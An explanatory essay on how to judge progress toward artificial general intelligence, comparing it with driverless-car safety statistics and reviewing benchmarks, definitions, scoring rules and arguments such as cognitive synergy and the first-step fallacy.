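# How to judge progress toward general intelligence when the goal itself cannot be tested

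## Why some engineering goals have no final test

AI researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine with the broad range of intellectual abilities found in people. The field's founders had such a machine in mind in the 1950s, and companies such as OpenAI now describe it as their ultimate goal. There is no agreed test for whether a machine qualifies. Evaluators instead give AI systems limited tests, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs, puzzles and school exams, and infer from the results whether the field is getting closer.

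An engineering goal reaches its end state when engineers have fully achieved it. A directional test is a limited test whose result people read as a sign of movement toward or away from the end state. Every directional test is a proxy, something people measure in place of what they want to know. Many engineering goals need no proxy because someone can check the end state directly.

### A bridge and a driverless car

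Before a bridge opens, engineers can park loaded trucks on the span, measure how far it sags and compare the result with the design limit. The designers set that limit before construction began, so the builder and client agree on what counts as finished. The test settles whether the builder has delivered what the client ordered, but it does not prove that the bridge will last a century, so inspectors keep going back.

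A final test needs conditions of use that engineers can write down and reproduce. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the policy research institute RAND, points out that most car parts meet this requirement. A manufacturer can check in a laboratory how fast a curtain air bag inflates at a range of temperatures, then crash a car to see whether the air bag works. A complete driverless car meets too many different situations on public roads for engineers to write down and reproduce them all.

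Engineers can still test whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver by driving it in ordinary traffic, counting the deaths and comparing the rate with that of human drivers. The test is difficult because deaths are rare for each mile of driving. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, but Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Setting 3/n equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives roughly 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average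 of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the cheapest version of the test, and it shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Once deaths occur, as they will in any large fleet, the distances grow. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock worked out the mileage for deaths and for injuries, with the years that the same hundred cars would need:

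| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a run with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

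If self-driving cars had a death rate only 5% lower than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show it. The human rate also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025, so the 2013 figure happens to still be usable.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That total is close to 275 million by coincidence, and it does not mean that the fleet has nearly passed the test. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The company gives no separate result for deaths because, it says,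 it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), Understanding AI's review of 78 serious crashes, includes one from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death on record, the same statistical method requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. The match is also inexact because the national death rate includes freeways and snow, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, and its total combines miles driven by many successive software releases.

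The injury result still looks solid. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by a road safety institute outside the company, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. But even with a clear event to count and a public database, its researchers first had to judge, report by report, which of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and they kept 22%.

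### Why the method does not carry over

The car test is slow, but we have everything it needs. Observers can recognise a death, miles measure exposure, and the death rate for human drivers is the benchmark to beat. Most important, the car is tested in the kind of traffic it will drive in, so rain, cyclists and bad junctions turn up about as often as they will in service.

If an AI system completes 300 tasks without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1% on tasks drawn at random from the same source. If that source was a list of programming jobs, the bound applies only to jobs on that list. It does not cover nursing or settling a quarrel between neighbours, and testing the system on ten thousand more programming jobs would not change that.

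A longer list of tasks would still be incomplete, because people keep inventing trades, games and tools, and the tasks on it would still need weights. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) is an essay by two researchers who were trying to build such a machine. In the discussion below it, Russell Wallace proposed a compound test made of many different tasks. Goertzel replied that there are various ways to weight the tasks, and that different systems would score highest under different weightings.

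The weight given to each kind of task can decide which system scores higher overall. Suppose one system scores 90% on office work and 30% on housework, and another scores 60% on both. If office work gets 80% of the weight, the first system wins by 78 to 60. If it gets only 30%, the first system loses by 48 to 60. For cars, the weights come from actual traffic, but for general intelligence somebody has to choose them.

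People do not agree on what general intelligence is, which makes progress toward it harder to judge. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which followed a 2009 workshop, found neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination for a roadmap. It concluded that human intelligence is so varied that a comprehensive and fine-grained measure of it in machines is practically impossible. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the six-level scheme that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must master before it counts as general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the magazine that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. The computer scientist Melanie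 Mitchell described how common definitions dropped physical work once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. Definitions therefore differ in which abilities they leave out as well as in how much ability they require.

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, listed ten properties of what they called wicked problems, with social policy in mind. Four of the ten, in the list that FoAM reproduces, fit general intelligence closely. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. It has no stopping rule, so people working on it can't tell from the problem itself when they have finished. Its solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and there is no immediate or ultimate test of them.

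Other items on Rittel and Webber's list fit AI development badly. They held that every attempt at a wicked problem is a one-shot operation, with no chance to learn by trial and error. A city, for example, cannot build a motorway as an experiment and then restore the neighbourhood it replaced. AI developers can train a system, test it, discard it and start again almost without limit, although each test is limited and none is final.

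The problem of building a driverless car is also partly wicked, because mileage can show how safe the cars are but not how safe they should be before a government allows them on the road. Waymo keeps these questions separate and does not present its crash comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough.

### Tests of arrival and tests of being halfway

Researchers have proposed several ways to recognise general intelligence once it is achieved. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The robot college student test requires a machine to earn a degree, assessed in the same way as human students. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks people are paid to do. Adams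 and colleagues adopted Nilsson's criterion as their working goal in the same article where they gave up on a fine-grained measure.

None of these is a final test the way a load test is. A judge's verdict depends on the judge, and a degree tests a sample of what universities teach. Nilsson's criterion comes closest to defining a set of tasks that could be sampled, but it leaves out everything people do without pay, and applying "most" requires a count of tasks that nobody has agreed on. Still, Goertzel and Wigmore reported broad agreement that goals of this sort make sense, even among researchers who disagreed about which was best.

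They found nothing comparable for partial progress, no way to show that a system is 25%, 50% or 75% of the way to human-level intelligence. Their candidates included understanding a story well enough to answer questions about it, getting through the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. For each task, some researchers thought it was central to the problem and that only a system already far along could do it. Others expected a program built for that one task to pass with no general ability at all. The essay concedes that the only way to find out is for many people to try very hard over a long period.

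Sources disagree about what passing the "coffee test" would show. The test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and work out how to make a pot of coffee. Goertzel and Wigmore list it as a test of partial progress toward general intelligence, while Scientific American describes it as a test of whether a machine has achieved it.

Progress toward the other two goals can be measured partway. A half-built bridge carries no traffic, but the drawings list every part, so the engineer knows what remains. If a car fleet has driven half the required distance without a death, engineers can conclude that its death rate is no worse than about twice the human one, which is a weaker result on the same scale. General intelligence has no drawings and no common scale. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the obstacle lies in intelligence itself,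 because its parts may achieve little until nearly all of them are in place.

### The vocabulary of measurement

The system being tested is usually a model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted, using large amounts of data, until it produces useful output such as text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running programs or using a web browser. Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

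Most of the remaining terms come from psychology and educational testing, and one invented example can illustrate them. Evaluators compare AI systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In this case, the tasks are 500 questions the evaluators wrote on contract law. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during the test. A model may score differently in a different harness.

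If the evaluators then call the score a measure of legal reasoning, they have named a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from behaviour. General intelligence is a construct too. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct it names. Several kinds of evidence bear on it:

- Content validity is how well the tasks cover the range of things the construct includes. Five hundred questions on contracts leave out criminal law.
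- Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct, such as two tests of legal reasoning that rank the systems alike. Discriminant evidence is that those two agree with each other more than either does with a test of chemistry.
- Criterion validity is how well scores match or predict an outcome outside the test, such as how often a law firm has to correct a system's drafts.

Systems that do well on one test often do well on others. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many tests.

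A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Some evaluators report a time horizon instead of a percentage. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. At 50%, a system with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Optimisation pressure is the push from developers or a training process to raise a particular score. A company that trains its model on contract questions may raise the model's benchmark score substantially, while a law firm using it still corrects as many drafts as before.

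## Stating the end state so that tests can bear on it

A definition of general intelligence determines which tests count as evidence of progress toward it. If the goal is a machine that can do people's jobs, evaluators should test it on those jobs. A memory test counts if the goal is a machine with a person's mental abilities, even though no employer would pay for the answers. The same system can therefore look close to the end state under one definition and far from it under another.

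### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". There is a good case for this definition because paid work draws on a wide mix of abilities, clients already know how to judge whether the work is good enough, and it doesn't matter how the machine does it. The definition also describes a change that would directly affect people's lives, whatever anyone thinks intelligence is.

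To test it, evaluators need a sample of valuable work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built one, *GDPval*, for OpenAI. They took the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy and picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in each. Professionals from these 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task took an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

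That figure is further from the charter's goal than it looks. The charter requires autonomy, but each GDPval task came with full instructions, and the model had no client or colleague to consult. The test also left out manual work and counted ties as successes, whereas the charter requires machines to outperform people.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the Remote Labor Index, which samples paid work differently. The index gives AI agents complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web applications, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. AI systems succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index launched in October 2025, and the best of them reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter. So in autumn 2025, machines' measured success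 at economically valuable work ranged from 2.5% to almost half, depending on which of the two samples was used.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for the research group Epoch AI. They expect scores to rise along with real usefulness. But they conclude that even high scores would not mean machines could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

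Evaluators also disagree about which work to sample. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most, so their benchmark, *GDPx*, covers chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, among others, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for comparing leading models, but a test that omits whole industries can't show whether machines outperform people at most economically valuable work.

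"Most" is as hard to define here as in Nilsson's criterion, because it could refer to occupations, hours or wages. The list of valuable work also changes as machines take it over, because once software does a task for pennies, employers stop paying people for it and it drops off the list.

OpenAI now relies less on the definition. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the company's 2026 principles put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and a spiritual concept cannot be tested.

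### Matching a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a machine that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They use mental abilities rather than earnings because a product such as the iPhone can make a lot of money without being intelligent. They argue that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent a century working out how human abilities fit together.

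The psychologists' map is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Researchers gave people many different tests, looked at which scores rose and fell together, and grouped the tests into broad abilities with narrower ones beneath them. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth ten points each, so 100 points means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
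|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Developers have since replaced both models, so the totals are out of date, and the uneven pattern of scores is more interesting. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing what it had recently learned. Users could work around this gap by pasting long documents into each conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds make a system look more general than it is.

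The definition allows for a large set of task descriptions with examples, which anyone can grade using the best tests available at the time. A developer can't raise the score just by training on one published set of questions. But two graders may reach different totals.

The theory of human abilities predates modern AI, so nobody designed it to favour a particular verdict on a machine. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that researchers must still choose how to adapt the tests, weight them and set the pass mark, and that they should disclose these choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps five domains and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. Under that scheme, a system with perfect scores in the four mental domains but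 no ability to sense or move would score 50%.

### How the scores combine

People who agree on the domains and the scores still need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose system A scores 100 in six domains and 0 in the other four, while system B scores 55 in all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten scores | 60 | 55 | A |
| Lowest score | 0 | 55 | B |
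| Number of domains at 50 or above | 6 | 10 | B |
| Number of domains at 60 or above | 6 | 0 | A |

Which rule makes sense depends on how the system will be used. A company that can limit A to work in its six strong domains should prefer A. If every job needs some of each of the ten abilities, A won't finish any jobs. All four rules give the same result for a system that scores 100 in every domain, but their results can differ for any other system.

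Taking the average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the GPT-5 result while varying how much it can do so, using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 it gives the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

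GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average in Fourati's version, one point more than in the original paper. It gets 50% at p = 0.5, 16% on the geometric mean and about 0% on the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results over p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The 24% is less solid than it looks because it depends on the number Fourati substituted for GPT-5's zero in memory storage. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he used one millionth instead. If he had used one thousandth, the geometric mean would have been about 31% instead of 16%, and the 24% would have risen too. He argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's scores on a hard puzzle benchmark, but percentages on two different tests have no common unit.

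Fourati's broader complaint is sound. On the ordinary average, raising memory storage from 0 to 30% adds three points, as much as raising reading from 70 to 100%. Under his measure, the memory improvement raises the score far more than the reading improvement does. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects which weaknesses developers gain most by fixing. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They note that a system could score 90% overall while having a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

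### A profile set against a sample of people

Google DeepMind's researchers leave out the total altogether. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, describe ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues propose to measure them in three stages:

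1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks the tasks and results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample represents the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Evaluators work out, for each faculty, what percentage of the people the system outperformed, and estimate the uncertainty.

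This scale is easier to interpret than a score out of 100, because beating 70% of people at a set of memory tasks has a plainer meaning than scoring 7 points out of 10 on them. On this scheme, a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others. A system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

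Requiring a system to pass on every faculty amounts to judging it by its lowest score. Most people in the sample would fail such a test, even though it is meant to represent ordinary human ability. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it is still below half.

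The framework is still a plan, and the paper's profiles describe three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them.

### Whether human tests work on machines

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) object to treating a machine's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

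Their argument rests on how psychologists build a test. In the simplest model, the score on one test item, X, depends on a hidden trait, ξ:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is the item's baseline, ε is random noise, and λ, the factor loading, is how strongly the trait shows up in the answer. Psychologists estimate these values from a sample of people. The test works the same way in another group only if people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without this property, called measurement invariance, people with equal scores may have different amounts of the trait.

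For example, people who can hold a long string of digits in mind also tend to reason well, so a digit test is some evidence of how well a person reasons. The same test isn't evidence of reasoning in a phone, which can store a million digits but can't reason about them.

Sühr and colleagues take their main example from personality questionnaires, where some items are scored in reverse. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scorer flips the second answer to 2, so the two average 3, the middle of the scale. Human averages are often near the middle too, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can appear to have a normal human personality.

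That evidence doesn't fully apply to tests of ability, because a model can't solve an algebra problem by agreeing with it. The risk with ability tests is that people will assume a machine with a high score has the other skills that the score would imply in a person. For example, someone who passes the bar exam usually knows not to invent cases. Sühr and colleagues mention the attention that a chatbot's bar exam result attracted, and then note that a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up.

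Burnell and colleagues, who use human baselines, can reply that they judge only what a system accomplishes, not how it does it, so they don't need to assume that machine memory works like human memory. They also propose collecting new human scores on the same tasks instead of relying on norms from old tests. Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to tell whether 70% on a new test is impressive.

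Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can be informative and that benchmarks are good at ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. But these rankings hold up only among models trained on the same data, so they offer little support for ranking a model against a person.

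Both sides can be right because they are defending different claims. If a machine outperforms 80% of a human sample on a set of memory tasks, evaluators can report that without any theory of the mind. To predict that it will remember things at work as well as a person at the 80th percentile, they need evidence that scores on those tasks relate to memory at work in the same way for machines as for people. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this research remains to be done.

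### Learning new skills efficiently

A machine can score high on a fixed list of skills through a huge amount of practice, or because its programmers built in the answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. Under his definition, a system is more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice, and if the new tasks differ more from those it has already met.

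Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game and play it equally well, one after five games and the other after five thousand. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the faster learner would count as more intelligent under Chollet's definition, provided that both started with the same knowledge. The definition justifies tests that use unfamiliar tasks and give few examples, and Chollet based the first ARC-AGI puzzle test on it.

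Efficiency is harder to measure than skill because the evaluator has to know what data the system learned from. A modern model has processed trillions of words, and its developer may not disclose what they were, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a puzzle is new to it. The definition also leaves out existing knowledge, which matters to an employer. A slow learner that already knows everything the job requires may be more useful than a fast one that has to start from nothing.

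### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter offered the most precise definition of all in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind and is also one of the authors of its 2026 framework. The informal version is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version refers to no human test and no human sample:

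Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game or an exam can be an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
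- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the universal intelligence of the agent, is the weighted sum of its rewards.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that try simple explanations first. Similarly, the correct answer on an intelligence test for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a complicated formula could produce 58.

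One of Legg and Hutter's simple environments has two actions, up and down, and rewards the agent whenever it switches from one to the other, so an agent that alternates collects every possible reward. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would collect a lot of reward in chess, but their measure gives little weight to complex environments such as chess, and Deep Blue would fail in almost every other environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher overall. Legg and Hutter think this is the right result for a measure of general intelligence.

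Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is impossible to compute. To find the shortest program that produces a given description, one would have to run all the shorter programs and see what they print. Some of them run forever, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop (the halting problem). *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests avoiding this problem with a related weighting, the speed prior. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes Υ as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

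A deeper difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, the length of a translation program. Legg and Hutter considered this minor, but each added bit halves a weight, so 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million.

Hutter himself later showed how much damage this does, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). He and Leike took an arbitrary computable agent and constructed an environment that gives no further reward once an agent acts differently from the chosen one. They then chose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the sum. With such choices, any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent with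 the top score on the original machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone can identify a natural reference machine.

The preference for simplicity is also a problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the entire score. The formula therefore still depends on a choice of weights, as Goertzel found with compound tests of everyday tasks, but here the choice of reference machine sets them. Chollet's measure has the same practical weakness, since his exact version also relies on the lengths of shortest programs.

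### What a testable statement must fix

A less ambitious statement can still be testable if it settles a few things before anyone runs the test.

A testable description of the end state must first specify the tasks, including how evaluators will sample them and what they will leave out. It also needs a comparison group, because a system can outperform the median adult at drafting a contract and still be worse than every practising lawyer. Burnell and colleagues compare machines with adults who finished secondary school, while GDPval uses professionals with at least four years in the job.

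The description of the end state needs to give the required reliability as a number. A system that gets each step of a job right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only 35% of the time, if errors are independent. A win rate like GDPval's doesn't give this number. Two equally good professionals would each win about half the comparisons between them, and a 50% win rate doesn't show whether the losing work was slightly worse or useless.

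The tools a test should allow depend on the goal. GDPval gave OpenAI's models web search because office workers have it. Burnell and colleagues point out that web search would turn a test of memory for historical events into a test of searching. The harness also affects the score. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% on one of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests with one harness and 99.9% with another.

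Finally, the statement needs a rule for combining scores, chosen before the scores come in. Otherwise, supporters of the system with the highest average will argue for averaging because it favors their system.

A statement that settles all of this might read as follows. The system receives tasks drawn at random from each of GDPval's 44 occupations, with web search and a code interpreter but no human help. It passes if, in every occupation, experienced professionals accept its work without corrections at least 90% of the time, and at least as often as they accept work from colleagues with four years' experience.

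GDPval has about 30 tasks per occupation. By the 3/n rule, a system would need to succeed on all 30 to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate in that occupation is no higher than 10%. Even this demanding test covers only computer work. Someone who thinks general intelligence includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen will reject this statement of the end state, but can point to the clause that needs changing.

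## Asking whether partial progress can show up in partial tests

A system that met this standard in 11 of the 44 occupations would have passed a quarter of the test. That would not show that it had a quarter of what general intelligence requires, or that its developers had done a quarter of the work. Goertzel and Wigmore explained why they suspected no test could show either.

### An unfinished system against a simple program

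Their argument starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence needs several components that support each other, such as different memory systems that each learn in their own way. They illustrate it with an imaginary design that has ten components:

1. All ten components together produce human-level intelligence.
2. Removing a few does far more than proportional damage. With eight components the system is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it may hardly be able to do anything.
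3. For any given task, someone can build a program that is much simpler than six of these components and does the task much better than the six do.
4. A test is made of tasks, so a simple special-purpose program will beat the unfinished general system on any test.

If this is right, a system's score on a partial test doesn't show whether it is partway to general intelligence. A partly built system may not be much use, just as two-thirds of a human brain may not be. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that researchers shouldn't worry much if they have no impressive results along the way.

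The third step matters most. With only the first two, tests would be weak but usable, because a system with eight components would still outscore one with six. To support the third step, Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that a component is harder to build if it has to cooperate with many others, as they found in their own work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general intelligence. This is only one project's experience, and they say they have proved nothing. Goertzel (2014) still described measures of partial progress as controversial and problematic. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) is a later attempt to state the hypothesis mathematically.

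The argument is also convenient for anyone whose project has little to show. A design that will never work and one that lacks only three parts would both get poor scores. Goertzel and Wigmore insist they would love to have a good test, and there is no reason to doubt them, but a funder still couldn't tell the two designs apart.

Tom Michael, who assesses people with brain injuries, described a related problem in the discussion below the essay. He can reliably measure whether a patient has trouble planning, but planning draws on many mental processes, and he often can't tell which of them the injury has damaged. Simpler tasks would isolate the damaged process, but in AI, special-purpose programs handle simple tasks best.

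### What multiplication does to a score

A calculation that is not in the essay makes the second step more concrete. Suppose that each of ten components has a quality between 0 and 1, and that the system's overall ability is the product of the ten. If every component has the same quality, the results are as follows:

| Quality of each component | Score on a test of the components | Overall ability |
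|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who saw only the component scores would think a system at 80% was nearly finished, when it has about a ninth of the ability it needs. Raising the component scores from 90% to 100% adds 65 points of overall ability. A special-purpose program can also stay ahead of the general system for a long time. If it does a job at 60%, the general system won't catch up until its components reach 95%.

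This illustration supports only part of the 2011 argument. Component scores and overall ability rise together, so the component test shows the direction of progress correctly, although it badly misstates the distance. It can get the direction wrong if evaluators leave out a component. Suppose nine components are at 0.95 and the tenth, which nobody tests, is at 0.2. The test score is 95%, and overall ability is 13%. The developers then perfect the nine tested components while the tenth slips to 0.1. The test score rises to 100%, but overall ability falls to 10%.

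Nobody knows whether the components multiply. Fourati cites psychological research in which poor working memory or slow processing limited people's reasoning, which suggests that a weak component can hold back the rest. His geometric mean is the tenth root of the same product, so it ranks systems in the same order, but it gives a system with every component at 0.8 a score of 80% instead of 11%. The two scores differ only in scale, and no experiment has settled which scale to use.

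### Early success and the first-step fallacy

Tests can also record real improvement along a path that never reaches the goal. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces this objection to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized what he called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been on a continuum toward general intelligence from the start, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress toward a moon landing.

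A monkey that climbs a tree does get closer to the moon. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Mount Everest instead of a tree. A climber who reaches the summit has covered about 9 of the roughly 384,000 kilometres to the moon. That measurement is correct, but the climber can't go any higher, and climbing doesn't help with building a rocket.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's first-hand account of the first year of machine translation research. Researchers solved many problems quickly and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. A count of solved problems would have made the field look almost finished.

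Dreyfus found the same pattern in chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Three years later, a ten-year-old beginner beat the program Simon had helped write.

But Dreyfus then drew too much from a few years of stagnation, which proved as poor a guide to the future as a few years of success. He concluded that a boundary was near, and that significant progress in chess and everyday language would have to wait for machines entirely different from digital computers. Digital computers have since beaten the world chess champion, and they now translate and hold conversations.

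Chess still supports his original point. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but Adams and colleagues note that it needed substantial reprogramming to work on any other problem. Decades of rising chess scores had therefore measured progress only in chess.

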